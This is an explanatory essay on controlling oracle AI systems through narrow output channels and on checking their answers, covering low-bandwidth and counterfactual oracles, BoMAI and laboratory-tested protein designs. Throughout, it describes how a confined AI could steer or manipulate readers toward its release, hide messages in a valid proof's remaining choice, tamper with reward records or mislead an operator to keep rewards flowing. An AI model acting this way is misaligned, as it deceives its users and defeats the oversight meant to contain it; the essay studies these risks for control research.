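# Narrow AI output channels and the explanations humans need to check answers

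## What is a narrow output channel, and why does it make answers hard to check?

An oracle AI is an AI system that affects the world only through people reading its answers to their questions. It has no robot arms, bank account or internet connection. *Oracle AI*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways of controlling such a system. Limited oracles already exist. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, repeats his example of the pocket calculator, which beats any person at arithmetic and does nothing else.

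A system's output channel is everything it can send to the people or machines outside it. A designer can leave this channel wide, letting the system write at any length, or narrow it until the system can send only "yes" or "no". A narrow channel is appealing when nobody is sure what the system is aiming at, but a system that can send only "yes" or "no" cannot show why its answer is right.

### Wrong answers and steering answers

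An oracle's answer may be wrong, as any expert's may be, or the system may have chosen it for its effect on the reader. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) locates the danger in the oracle's user, because the oracle can influence the world only through that person. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) list ways a skilled oracle might use this influence to gain more control: social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, or answers that change the world in small ways that eventually lead to its release. They add that weak versions of this already exist in news programs that feed readers whatever supports their views.

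An answer can have either fault without the other. Suppose an oracle names the company whose shares will rise most next week, investors hear the forecast and buy, and the shares rise. The forecast was correct because people heard it, and it would have passed a check on accuracy.

The steering worry assumes that the system has goals, and some people doubt that a system built only to answer questions needs any. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk quoted in the reading guide, replied that finding a good answer among all possible responses is itself a search directed at a target, and that the system has to plan what to learn and how to think. His argument shows that a strong oracle must optimise for something, but not that its target includes the reader's behaviour. Bostrom allows that an oracle might be a tool with no agency. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst. In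 their model, at least one of the oracle's possible outputs would lead to its release, and the oracle values release above everything else and is clever enough to find that output. They assume this because nobody knows how capable such systems will become, and a design that works in the hardest case also works in easier ones.

### Measuring the channel in bits

Bandwidth is the number of bits a system can choose to send. If the system must pick one of N permitted messages, its bandwidth is log₂ N, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to single out one message. A list of 32 answers gives 5 bits and a list of 1,024 gives 10. Bits add up over successive answers, so two 5-bit answers have the same total bandwidth as one 10-bit answer.

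| What the system may send | Number of possible outputs | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| A protein sequence of 300 residues | 20³⁰⁰, about 10³⁹⁰ | 300 × log₂ 20 ≈ 1,297 bits |
| A page of 3,000 characters (26 letters and the space) | 27³⁰⁰⁰, about 10⁴²⁹⁴ | 3,000 × log₂ 27 ≈ 14,300 bits |

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once in the chain. There are 20 standard amino acids, so each position carries log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits, compared with about 4.75 bits for a character from the 27-symbol alphabet. The figure for the page is an upper limit, since most strings of 3,000 characters are gibberish.

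Somewhere between the second row and the third, there are too many possible answers for people to consider each one in advance. With one bit, the people asking can decide beforehand what they would do if the answer were "yes" and what they would do if it were "no". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave this as the reason for trusting a one-bit channel in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010): when people can consider everything the system could do, they can be fairly sure that it will not surprise them. A patient committee could still go through 1,024 answers this way, but nobody could go through 10³⁹⁰ proteins.

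A channel's outputs include everything the reader can notice. Silence is an output, so a system that may answer "yes" or "no" or decline to answer has three. Timing also counts, so if a yes-or-no reply can arrive in any one of 60 distinguishable seconds, the system has 120 possible outputs, which is nearly 7 bits instead of 1. Christiano removes the information carried by timing by accepting the system's message only during a fixed period, such as the first ten minutes, and always reporting the result exactly when that period ends.

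Bandwidth measures how much choice the system has, but even a one-bit answer can have large consequences. If a government asks an AI system which of two policies to adopt and follows the answer, that one bit determines the policy.

### Four ways to rely on an answer

Even experts can misjudge a bare answer, which is one given without proof, reasons or evidence. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) recounts that human experts at first dismissed its 37th move in the second game as a mistake, but the move later proved decisive. A Go board has 361 points, so a move carries at most about 8.5 bits of information. The experts could not have learned from those bits that they were wrong, and found out only by watching the rest of the game.

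People can come to rely on an answer by checking a certificate, weighing a rationale, testing the outcome or trusting a track record.

A certificate is extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer without trusting whoever sent it. For example, suppose someone asks an AI system whether 1,001 is composite, meaning that it is the product of smaller whole numbers. If the system adds "7" to its answer of "yes", anyone can divide 1,001 by 7, get exactly 143, and be certain. The LessWrong post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* defines NP as the class of yes-or-no questions for which a certificate can confirm a positive answer efficiently, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the question. The definition doesn't cover negative answers, which may have no short certificate.

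A rationale is an account in words of why an answer is right or how the system reached it. It may persuade without proving the answer. For example, a system could write that 1,001 is surely composite because most large odd numbers are, but the same reasoning would apply to 1,009, which is prime. Flaws in longer rationales are harder to spot. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found, in a user study with 205 participants, that skilfully framed explanations can keep people trusting a wrong recommendation. A rationale may also misreport what produced the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave language models hints along with their questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned them. In the baseline condition of one experiment, it did so 51.4% of the time. Explicitly instructing the models to acknowledge hints raised the rate,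 but accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% and the models became more susceptible to the hints.

Whether a text serves as a certificate or only as a rationale depends on who reads it. A long proof in ordinary mathematical prose is a certificate for a specialist who follows every line, but only a rationale for someone who skims it and admires the notation. AI judges can have a similar weakness. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026), an essay on AI systems that grade proofs, reports that these judges are lenient and reward authoritative-looking typesetting over correctness. It proposes writing the proof in a formal language that a program can check, which moves the difficulty to whether the formal statement matches what people meant to ask (the specification gap). A certificate also doesn't have to bring understanding. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976,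 they reduced it to 1,936 configurations and had a computer work through them, and no mathematician could take in the whole argument by reading it.

People can test an answer by acting on it, or waiting, and then checking the outcome. An investor can see after a week which shares rose, and a laboratory can make the protein and measure whether it does the job. These tests require nothing more from the system, but the result comes late, after people have bought the shares or made the protein. A laboratory also learns only about the properties it thought to measure.

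Relying on a system's track record takes no extra work when a new answer arrives. If the system has been right on 990 of its last 1,000 questions, people will tend to believe the next answer. But accuracy is an average over many inputs and gives no guarantee for any particular one, as Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and colleagues point out in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The average is even weaker evidence if the system has aims of its own, since it could answer honestly a thousand times and use its answer to steer people on the question that matters to it.

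Of the four, certificates and rationales need extra bits from the system, and the system chooses those bits. Outcome tests and track records need no bits beyond the answers themselves. If the question had been "name a prime factor of 1,001", the reply "7" would be its own certificate and need no extra bits, but only because that answer is already wider than one bit.

### Remaining choice

A certificate rules out false messages, but when more than one message can pass the check, the system can still steer by choosing among them. For example, suppose the system may send any whole number from 2 to 1,000, and the checker accepts a number only if it is prime and divides 1,001. Before the check there are 999 possible messages, or almost 10 bits. Since 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13, only three of them pass. The check removes more than 8 bits of freedom, and the choice among the three remaining messages leaves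 the system log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

This leftover freedom to choose among all the messages that would pass the check is the sender's remaining choice. It can have practical effects even in this simple case. Suppose a workshop has to pack 1,001 parts into equal boxes and will use whichever factor it receives. The answers 7, 11 and 13 are all correct, so by choosing one, the system decides how many parts go in each box.

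Long proofs leave the sender far more choice. The sender can choose the order of some steps, name the variables, and add unnecessary steps while keeping the proof valid. If a proof has just twenty places where either of two wordings would work, it has 2²⁰ valid versions, about a million, and choosing among them gives the sender 20 bits to use. Christiano's example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. He wrote that the proof might be valid and still contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the system more influence. One reply under his post describes the goal as removing every degree of freedom except correctness.

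Sometimes it is easy to write a rule that accepts exactly one answer. If the workshop asks for the smallest prime factor, only the answer 7 passes, so no choice remains. Such a rule is much harder to write and enforce for a proof of any substantial length.

### The tension

A narrow channel limits how much a system can steer people, because the system has few messages to choose from. It doesn't limit errors, since a "yes" from a system that guessed looks the same as a "yes" from one that worked out the answer. Checking answers limits errors, but most ways of checking give the system more room to steer. A certificate adds room only if the system can choose among several valid ones. There may be a great many, or only one, as when the certificate must be a number's smallest prime factor. A rationale is worse, because no fixed rule decides whether it passes. It passes if a reader finds it convincing,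 and a system trying to steer people would try to make it convincing. Outcome tests and track records keep the channel narrow, but outcome tests give results only after people have acted on the answer, and a good track record doesn't guarantee that the current answer is right.

The conflict between keeping a channel narrow and being able to check its answers does not arise in every case. It is sharpest when people need to know whether an answer is right before they act, the answer has no short proof that they could check, and they have reason to distrust the system. Those are also the conditions under which someone would want to confine a powerful system.

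Designers have responded in four ways. Some keep the channel narrow, like Armstrong and O'Rourke with their low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list of answers thought to be safe. Others try to remove the system's motive to steer its readers by arranging its rewards so that it gains nothing from what they do. A third group has a program read the whole proof and shows people only whether the program accepts or rejects it. The rest widen the channel and add safeguards, such as a rival system that argues the other side (debate) or a verifier that questions a single system. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that using such a verifier is possible under certain conditions.

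## Why have some proposals kept the answer bare, and how do they check it?

When an oracle gives answers without explanations, people have to check the answers by their outcomes or trust the system's track record. Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors have proposed designs that rely on one or the other, and their earliest paper on the subject shows how uncomfortable the choice is.

### Throttling and its limits

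Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised designers in 2012 to limit an oracle's replies to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Armstrong repeated the reasoning in a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), arguing that a system with three possible replies would need much longer to persuade anyone to release it. He had some informal evidence that conversation is dangerous. Yudkowsky had played a confined AI in five text conversations and persuaded three opponents to let him out, though each had been offered $10 to refuse. Five games among volunteers prove little about real systems, but Yudkowsky could not have won any of them if he had been limited to those three replies.

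The same 2012 paper also favors answers that people can understand and check independently. This preference conflicts with keeping answers bare. Engineers who ask whether a bridge design will carry its load cannot check a bare "yes" without redoing the whole calculation or seeing the oracle's figures, and a page of those figures could carry as many bits as 9,000 answers with three options each.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also pointed out limits of throttling. Many small answers can add up to a long message, since a hundred three-way answers carry about 158 bits, enough to spell out 33 characters. An oracle can write a sentence this way only if its users' questions let it, but users who want a long answer may well ask for it piece by piece, and so rebuild the wide channel that the designers had removed. The answer "undetermined" is another weakness. Suppose researchers ask about several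 approaches to a disease, and the oracle replies "undetermined" to every question about one of them. The researchers will probably move their money to the others. If the oracle did know the answers, they would have a hard time proving it.

Designers can let the oracle say slightly more in each reply. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers letting it give a probability to three figures, such as 0.437. That reply has about a thousand possible values, or 10 bits, which is about as much information as six three-way answers. People may need fewer follow-up questions as a result, so the total across the conversation matters more than the size of any one answer.

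### A list of safe answers

An oracle with limited output still needs an incentive to answer correctly. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a short list of permitted answers, and its incentive is a reward that depends on what happens afterwards.

People first draw up the list, called L, leaving out anything that might lead to the oracle's release. For open-ended questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest harmful message, and allowing only messages shorter than K. If K were 10 bits, the oracle could send any of the 1,023 binary messages of nine bits or fewer, counting the empty one. But nobody knows how to measure K. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that an unsure designer may have to settle for a much shorter list than the question calls for.

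The reward must also be episodic, meaning that the oracle tries to maximize only the reward for its next answer. An oracle that pursued longer-term goals could give a series of answers, each harmless alone, that together lead to its release.

The question itself lies partly in the list and partly in the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a list of companies on a stock exchange, with the unspoken question of which share will do best over the next week. The reward for naming company o is

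R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list. They leave r(o) undefined, but the formula makes sense if it is the company's rank at the end of the week, with 1 for the best performer. With 32 companies on the list, the best earns (32 − 1)/31 = 1, the fourth best earns 28/31, or about 0.90, and the worst earns 0. The oracle never explains its choice. Investors act on the answer, the market ranks the shares, and the ranking fixes the reward.

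Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. People always read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so an answer can change the result that is supposed to check it. Armstrong and O'Rourke say a question is safe in this respect if it is "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle speaks. For example, suppose that without any forecast company A would rise 5% and company B 4%. If a forecast adds half a point to whichever company it names, B reaches only 4.5% when named, so A remains the best answer. If a forecast adds two points, B reaches 6% when named and beats A. Both answers now earn the full reward, so the oracle can again choose between them, even though the list is short and the market checks the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that in the worst questions, the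 oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

Many useful questions have no market that can be used to score the answers. If a funder backs the research project that the oracle recommends from a list, nobody can say how well the alternatives would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose also funding a project drawn at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The judges' assessment of the projects can be entirely subjective, because a capable oracle could learn to predict it.

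If judges would rank all the projects consistently, the stock formula's fraction (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1) is exactly the chance that the project ranked r wins this comparison against another drawn at random. An oracle that earns a fixed reward for each win therefore does best, on average, by naming the top project, and the funder has to pay for only two projects. One win is weak evidence that a recommendation is good, though, because a system choosing blindly would beat the random rival half the time. Ten wins in a row would happen by luck only about once in a thousand tries, but if each comparison takes a year, that evidence takes ten years to collect. The oracle is also rewarded for picking a project that the judges will admire, which may not be the best one.

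### The 2019 contest

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask oracles, including $350 for the best low-bandwidth question. He acknowledged in *Contest* that making oracles safe limits their users, who can no longer ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms. His own example was a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects, with the same random comparison at the end of a year.

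Armstrong announced two winners of the low-bandwidth prize, William_S and Wei_Dai, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020). William_S proposed that people list possible lines of criticism of a plan for building a safe AI. The oracle picks one, and people pick another at random, spend equal time on both, and judge which was more useful. Wei_Dai suggested asking the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress. Each allowed answer pairs a location on Earth with a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. Wei_Dai also entered a question about the most serious bug in a piece of software, with each answer naming a location in the code and a type of bug.

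The table compares these questions. Only the million projects is a figure from the contest, and the other list sizes are illustrative.

| Question | Allowed answers | Bandwidth | How people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which share will do best this week? | 32 companies | 5 bits | Watch prices for a week |
| Which criticism of this plan is most useful? | 1,024 lines of thought | 10 bits | Think about it and a random alternative |
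| Where is the worst bug? | 100,000 lines of code × 4 bug types | about 18.6 bits | Experts inspect that line |
| Which project should we fund? | 1,000,000 projects | about 19.9 bits | Fund it and a random rival for a year |
| Where is evidence of the worst crime? | Every 10-metre square of land × 8 places to look | about 43 bits | Search there |

The crime question stretches the idea of a short list, because nobody could consider in advance every answer that 43 bits can encode. The oracle is limited there to giving coordinates, so it cannot compose a message except by hiding one in them.

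Because the oracle's answer to the bug question points to a line of code, experts can check it without an explanation. They can open the line and find, for example, a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of its allotted memory. But this confirms only that the line contains a bug. If the software has 50 bugs, the oracle can still choose among 50 answers that would pass the check, which leaves it 5.6 bits of choice. The reward grows with the seriousness of the bug, so the oracle has a reason to name the worst one, but the experts cannot tell whether it has done so without finding the other 49.

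Wei_Dai also proposed a general version, in which the oracle picks the best course of action from a list written by people, and judges later reward it according to the consequences. A commenter pointed out that a hostile AI might be about to emerge and might give the oracle the maximum reward if it won. If one action on the list would stop that AI, the oracle would do best by recommending a different one. The scheme can fail this way even if every action on the list is harmless, because the oracle's answer helps decide who grades it.

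### Splitting a long answer

Some questions have more possible answers than a designer considers safe to let one oracle choose from. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a designer who is confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe but wants to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer. Each would choose from 32 messages that the designer considers safe, but together they could send any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, and the designer is not confident that every pair is safe.

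Whether this is dangerous depends on when the designer can check the first half. If she can check it at once, she runs the first oracle, verifies its answer, rewards it and shuts it down before running the second, so the first has nothing to gain from what the second sends. If she can check the halves only when she has both, the two oracles are still waiting for their rewards when the second answer arrives. Each could then send half of a message that, read whole, might lead her to release them, and release is worth more to them than any reward for honesty.

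Suppose two oracles each supply the position of one dial on a combination lock, with 32 positions per dial. If each dial clicks at its correct position, the designer can test each answer separately. If the lock only opens when both dials are right, she has to accept both answers before she learns anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke favour questions like the clicking lock because checking each part ends one episode before the next begins. The clicking lock also leaves no choice among correct answers, since only one position on each dial clicks.

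People also need an oracle least for questions like this. Without one, the designer could open the clicking lock in at most 64 trials, compared with up to 1,024 for the silent one. The oracle is worth having only if each trial is slow or expensive. If each trial meant funding a research project for a year, cutting 64 trials to two would be an enormous saving.

The scheme also assumes that the oracle cares only about its current answer. A designer can set the reward that way, but one entrant conceded in the discussion under *Contest* that the designer has little control over whether training produces a system with such limited aims. A system that also cares about future rewards may behave identically during training. If training produces such a system, waiting for each check to finish does not prevent it from planning across questions.

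### What a track record can prove

Checking every answer by its outcome is slow, so a user might check some answers thoroughly and trust the rest. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a way to do this, in which people ask only questions they could solve themselves given enough time. Once the oracle has answered, they pick perhaps a thousand answers at random and check each one fully. They must wait until then to choose, because an oracle that could tell which questions were tests might answer those differently.

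If people check n independent answers from an oracle and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because an oracle with error rate p gets all n answers right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand checked answers without an error put the limit at about 0.3%, whether the oracle has answered two thousand questions in all or two million. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million.

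The rule works only if the tested questions are a fair sample of the questions that matter. By design, the audit includes only questions that people can solve, but they most want an oracle for questions they cannot solve. A thousand correct answers about known chemistry are not firm evidence that an answer about a new drug is correct. Choosing the test questions at random afterwards does not help, because the hard questions were never in the pool.

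A random audit is also likely to miss a single lie. If an oracle lies once in 10,000 answers, an audit of 1,000 of them has a 10% chance of including the lie. Even if the audit finds the lie, people may have already acted on it.

The companion paper also suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, on the grounds that a lie would work only if they all told the same one. A narrow channel weakens this check. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", only one is false, so any two lying oracles will agree. With 1,024 possible answers, two oracles that picked false answers at random would agree about once in 1,023 tries. But lying oracles need not pick at random, and a commenter on the contest asked whether they might agree because there is only one most profitable lie.

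### Proteins tested in the laboratory

Biologists already act on bare answers from AI systems when they make and test proteins the systems designed. A common task is to design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, perhaps to block it.

Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, set two AI models from his employer, Anthropic, to design binders for 16 targets. The models had 24 to 48 hours for each campaign, chose their own methods and returned 30 ranked designs per target. They ran software on rented computers and had connections to email, so they were not confined oracles. They also left records of their decisions, but the two outside laboratories that tested the designs received bare answers, consisting of only the sequences in shuffled order, without the model that had produced each one or the rank it had been given.

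The output channel was wide, however, because the designs were 50 to 120 residues long and a single sequence could carry roughly 216 to 519 bits. People could not vet a list of possible answers in advance, so they relied on the test.

One target clumped together and gave no usable result. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) attached to their targets. At that rate, a team that makes 30 designs can expect several to work, so laboratory testing is practical, but the rate is far too low to trust an untested sequence. The test also had errors. The two laboratories agreed on 1,099 of the 1,235 designs that both measured (89%), so the study needed rules for settling the rest.

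Success rates also differ widely between targets, which the average does not show. For TREM2, a receptor on the surface of cells, 72 of 90 designs worked. For a bacterial protein that binds the sugar maltose, none of 90 did. By the rule of three, the true success rate of those methods on the bacterial protein is probably below about 3.3%, however well they did on other targets. *AI-enabled discovery and biochemical optimization of minibinders targeting cancer cell-surface proteins* reports that one design program's success varied widely even across three members of a single protein family. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports success rates from 10% to 100% for one design program, while *Beyond Structure and Affinity* (2026) reports that most designs fail in the laboratory.

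Before paying for a test, a team can consult a confidence score. Structure-prediction models take the sequences of the design and its target, predict the shape the two proteins would form together, and estimate how reliable that prediction is. Anyone with the software can calculate the score from the sequences, so this is one of the few checks a team can make before the test result without the designer sending anything extra.

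The score helps, but not enough to replace the test. Shanehsazzadeh scored every design again after the campaigns and used average precision, which equals 1 for a perfect ranking, to measure how well the score separated binders from failures. Average precision was 0.52 on average, compared with 0.31 for a random order. The models had ranked their designs largely by such scores, and 49% of their top choices worked, compared with 28% of all the designs in the same rankings. But the score was no use for identifying the targets where nearly every design failed. The three least successful targets had median scores between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with 0.72 for two successful ones.

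Other teams have found similar limits. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (2025) compared scores across 3,766 designs that laboratories had already tested. The best score improved average precision 1.4-fold over a commonly used one, but performance still varied by target. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *ProtDBench* that studies evaluate designs so differently that their scores are hard to compare.

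A designer can also optimize for the score itself. The models in Anthropic's study filtered and improved their designs with the same three predictors that supplied the confidence score, so a high score partly reflected that optimization. Seven predictors not used in the ranking separated binders from failures slightly better, with an average precision of 0.57. This is consistent with the designs having been optimized for the original score, but the gap is small, and averaging seven predictors may simply work better than averaging three. A system trying to get a bad design approved would have even more reason to optimize for the score, so people still need to test designs in the laboratory.

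The laboratory tests checked whether the proteins attach to their targets, but neither laboratory worked out the structure of any design attached to its target, so nobody knows whether they attach where the models predicted. At least 72 different sequences pass the TREM2 test, which leaves a designer 6.2 bits of choice, and the full number must be far greater. These sequences may differ in ways that no one has measured. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could offer brilliant technology containing undetectable "poison pills", and a protein that does its job and also does something else would fit that description. One laboratory also tested some of the designs against an unrelated protein, to catch any that stick to everything.

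## Is a long explanation safe if the system gains nothing by persuading?

A protein with a hidden second function is mainly a worry if its designer had a reason to look for one, and the same goes for text. Suppose one page in 10¹⁰⁰ would talk its reader into something disastrous. A system that ignores its effect on readers will practically never produce that page, but one that searches for it might. Some researchers have therefore left the output channel wide and tried to remove the system's reason to search. If they succeeded, a system could explain its answers at any length, and people could examine its reasons.

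### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke reward only for answers nobody reads, works like this. People first choose a quantity F that they will be able to measure, such as a company's profit in three months. Then:

1. The oracle produces its prediction, o, and nobody looks at it yet.
2. Chance decides whether an "erasure event", E, happens. Its probability is small, say 1%.
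3. If E does not happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read o.
4. If E happens, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for how close it came.

The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)². If F is a profit equally likely to be 4 or 8, a prediction of o = 6 scores −4 either way, while a prediction of 8 scores 0 or −16, which averages −8. In general, the expected score is −Var(F) − (𝔼(F) − o)². The oracle cannot control the variance, so it maximizes its expected score by setting o equal to 𝔼(F).

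The system gets a reward only in episodes with an erasure, when nobody reads its answer o. The expected value that matters is therefore 𝔼(F | E), the average of F over those episodes, where o cannot influence F. When people do read o, the reward is zero whether or not the answer is manipulative.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If the prediction became public, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from the erased episodes, where nobody saw the prediction, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published predictions still had an average squared error of about 19 over the 26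 companies, because publishing a prediction of p raised the profit from p to 1.3p.

An oracle rewarded for being right after publication would have predicted 10.5 for the same company, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The prediction would have been exactly right and would have raised the profit by 4.5. Publishing the counterfactual oracle's prediction of 6 also changes the profit, but the oracle gains nothing from the change. However, its answers describe a world in which nobody has heard them, and *Contest* warns that such an answer might not mean anything real to the people who read it.

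The design also restricts the questions. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, the answer is informative only if they test the treatment whenever an erasure happens. They also must not put an erased question to another oracle, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer. Feedback is also scarce. If erasures happen 1% of the time, it takes about 100,000 questions to collect a thousand scored answers.

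### Rewarding the explanation

Armstrong and O'Rourke put no limit on how much the oracle writes. People can ask many questions in one episode and add up the scores, so an answer could contain a thousand separate forecasts. A researcher who asks about a drug could get its predicted effect overall and in each age group, and the oracle would be rewarded only for the accurate forecasts.

The reward formula implies that the oracle gets no reward for making its rationale true or clear, though this is an inference and not a claim that Armstrong and O'Rourke make. If the oracle writes "6, because the firm is about to lose its largest customer", the automatic judge compares only the 6 with the profit. The reward is the same whether the reason is true, false or nonsense. The oracle therefore has no incentive to either mislead or inform its readers, so whatever it adds after the number depends on habits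 left over from training.

Entrants in Armstrong's contest looked for ways to score the text itself. One proposed asking the oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, during some future period. If an erasure occurred, researchers would write their posts without seeing the prediction, and a machine-learning model would measure how similar the prediction was to those posts. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong gave the prize for counterfactual questions to Wei_Dai and described the best entries as ones where the oracle tells people what they would have achieved if they had done the work.

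This rewards an explanation only for resembling one that people would have written. Readers can trust it about as much as they trust their colleagues, but it cannot explain anything their colleagues would not have worked out in the time allowed. Another entrant, evhub, suggested letting the person who writes the comparison answer consult the oracle on smaller questions, which could let the oracle explain more. Similarity is also a poor test of correctness, because a proof with one wrong line looks very much like a correct proof. The oracle would lose little reward for that error, even if it invalidated the proof.

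Long text can also be dangerous even when the oracle has no motive of its own. One entrant suggested that people promise to write, if the oracle stays silent, the most useful message they can to their past selves a week earlier, which the oracle would then predict. But the entrant noted that a hostile AI that took over during the silent week could write the message instead, and an accurate oracle would deliver it. The entrant concluded that all high-bandwidth oracles carry this risk. People could reduce it by using no oracles for N days whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead stays silent. This would stop a hostile system from relaying messages back through a chain of oracles, though it could still send one back a single step.

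### Is the motive really gone?

Like the low-bandwidth oracle, the counterfactual oracle must care only about the current episode. Armstrong told a reader of *Oracle paper*, his online post about the design, that people can define the reward that way and train the oracle on it, but that training may still produce a system with other aims.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design in machine-learning terms. People or machines produce the correct answer independently, and the system learns from the difference between that answer and its own. The post quotes Christiano's argument for choosing the training questions at random after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict which questions will be chosen, it cannot notice any difference between training questions and real ones, so a system that behaves well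 on the training questions should behave well on the others.

The post still lists the system's aims as an unsolved problem. One system might aim at accuracy, and another at whatever number the grading computer records. They would behave identically until the second found a way to tamper with the computer. A commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* points out that people could not catch the tampering by watching the erased episodes, because the design depends on no one watching them.

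The scheme is also weaker if several firms build their own counterfactual oracles to predict the stock market and their erasures happen at different times. One firm's erased episodes would then still contain the other firms' published forecasts. The oracles would learn from each other's effects on the market, and self-fulfilling predictions could return.

### A sealed room with a human judge

A person can try to judge an argument, though an automatic judge cannot. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a setup that keeps a human judge and uses a locked door to remove the system's motive to influence the outside world. The system, called boxed myopic AI (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each of a fixed number of steps, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives a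 reward between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining reward is zero.

BoMAI chooses its text to maximize the total reward for the current episode. Anything the operator does outside comes too late to change that total, so BoMAI would gain nothing from a plan to acquire power there.

BoMAI also has to believe that it gains nothing by persuading the operator. Cohen and colleagues imagine an advanced system that is unsure whether its reward is the number the operator typed or the number stored in the computer's memory. If it believed the reward was the stored number, it might try to gain by tricking the operator into starting something that later alters the memory. To discourage such beliefs, they penalize each model of the world for the memory it uses during an episode. A model with ℓ cells of memory gets a starting weight proportional to βˡ, where β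 is between 0 and 1. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode takes extra memory, so a severe penalty favours models in which the outside world doesn't change until the door opens.

Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that harmful models need more memory than an accurate harmless one. To support this, they found that high-scoring game-playing programs used more memory in larger game environments. That finding is only loosely related to the assumption. The guarantee also covers only the long run, and they call the algorithm "wildly intractable".

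The room has a clear advantage over the counterfactual oracle as a setting for explanations, because the operator can ask for reasons, question them and reward the ones that seem good. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that correctness counts only as far as the operator can recognize it. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of an earlier version of their work, Christiano objected that users would get answers that look good rather than answers that are good, and would fall behind people with better advisers.

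In a more alarming example from Wei_Dai, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the right answer is "yes", BoMAI would answer "no", because an operator who heard "yes" would leave the room and the rewards would stop. The locked door removes BoMAI's incentive to influence what happens outside, but creates an incentive to keep the operator in the room.

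Cohen replied that people can recover from bad answers if the system has no goals outside the room. A cancer researcher could test a proposal in the laboratory, find that it fails, and be better able to judge the next one. The operator could also ask, in a later episode, for the best argument against an earlier answer. Wei_Dai answered that BoMAI would also choose the counterargument for its persuasiveness, so the operator would need a reply to that, and so on through a growing tree of arguments. If every argument had three plausible replies and the dispute ran ten steps deep, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, lines of argument to follow. The idea behind debate is to have a rival system do this search.

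Wei_Dai also worried that BoMAI might talk the operator into a world view that justifies generous rewards, and that the operator would then spread it. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely, since nothing in BoMAI's reward favours spreading an idea outside the room. Wei_Dai still put the chance above 90% that something like hypnosis would be BoMAI's best strategy if episodes had enough exchanges and answers were long enough. Wei_Dai suggested limiting both, which would narrow the channel again.

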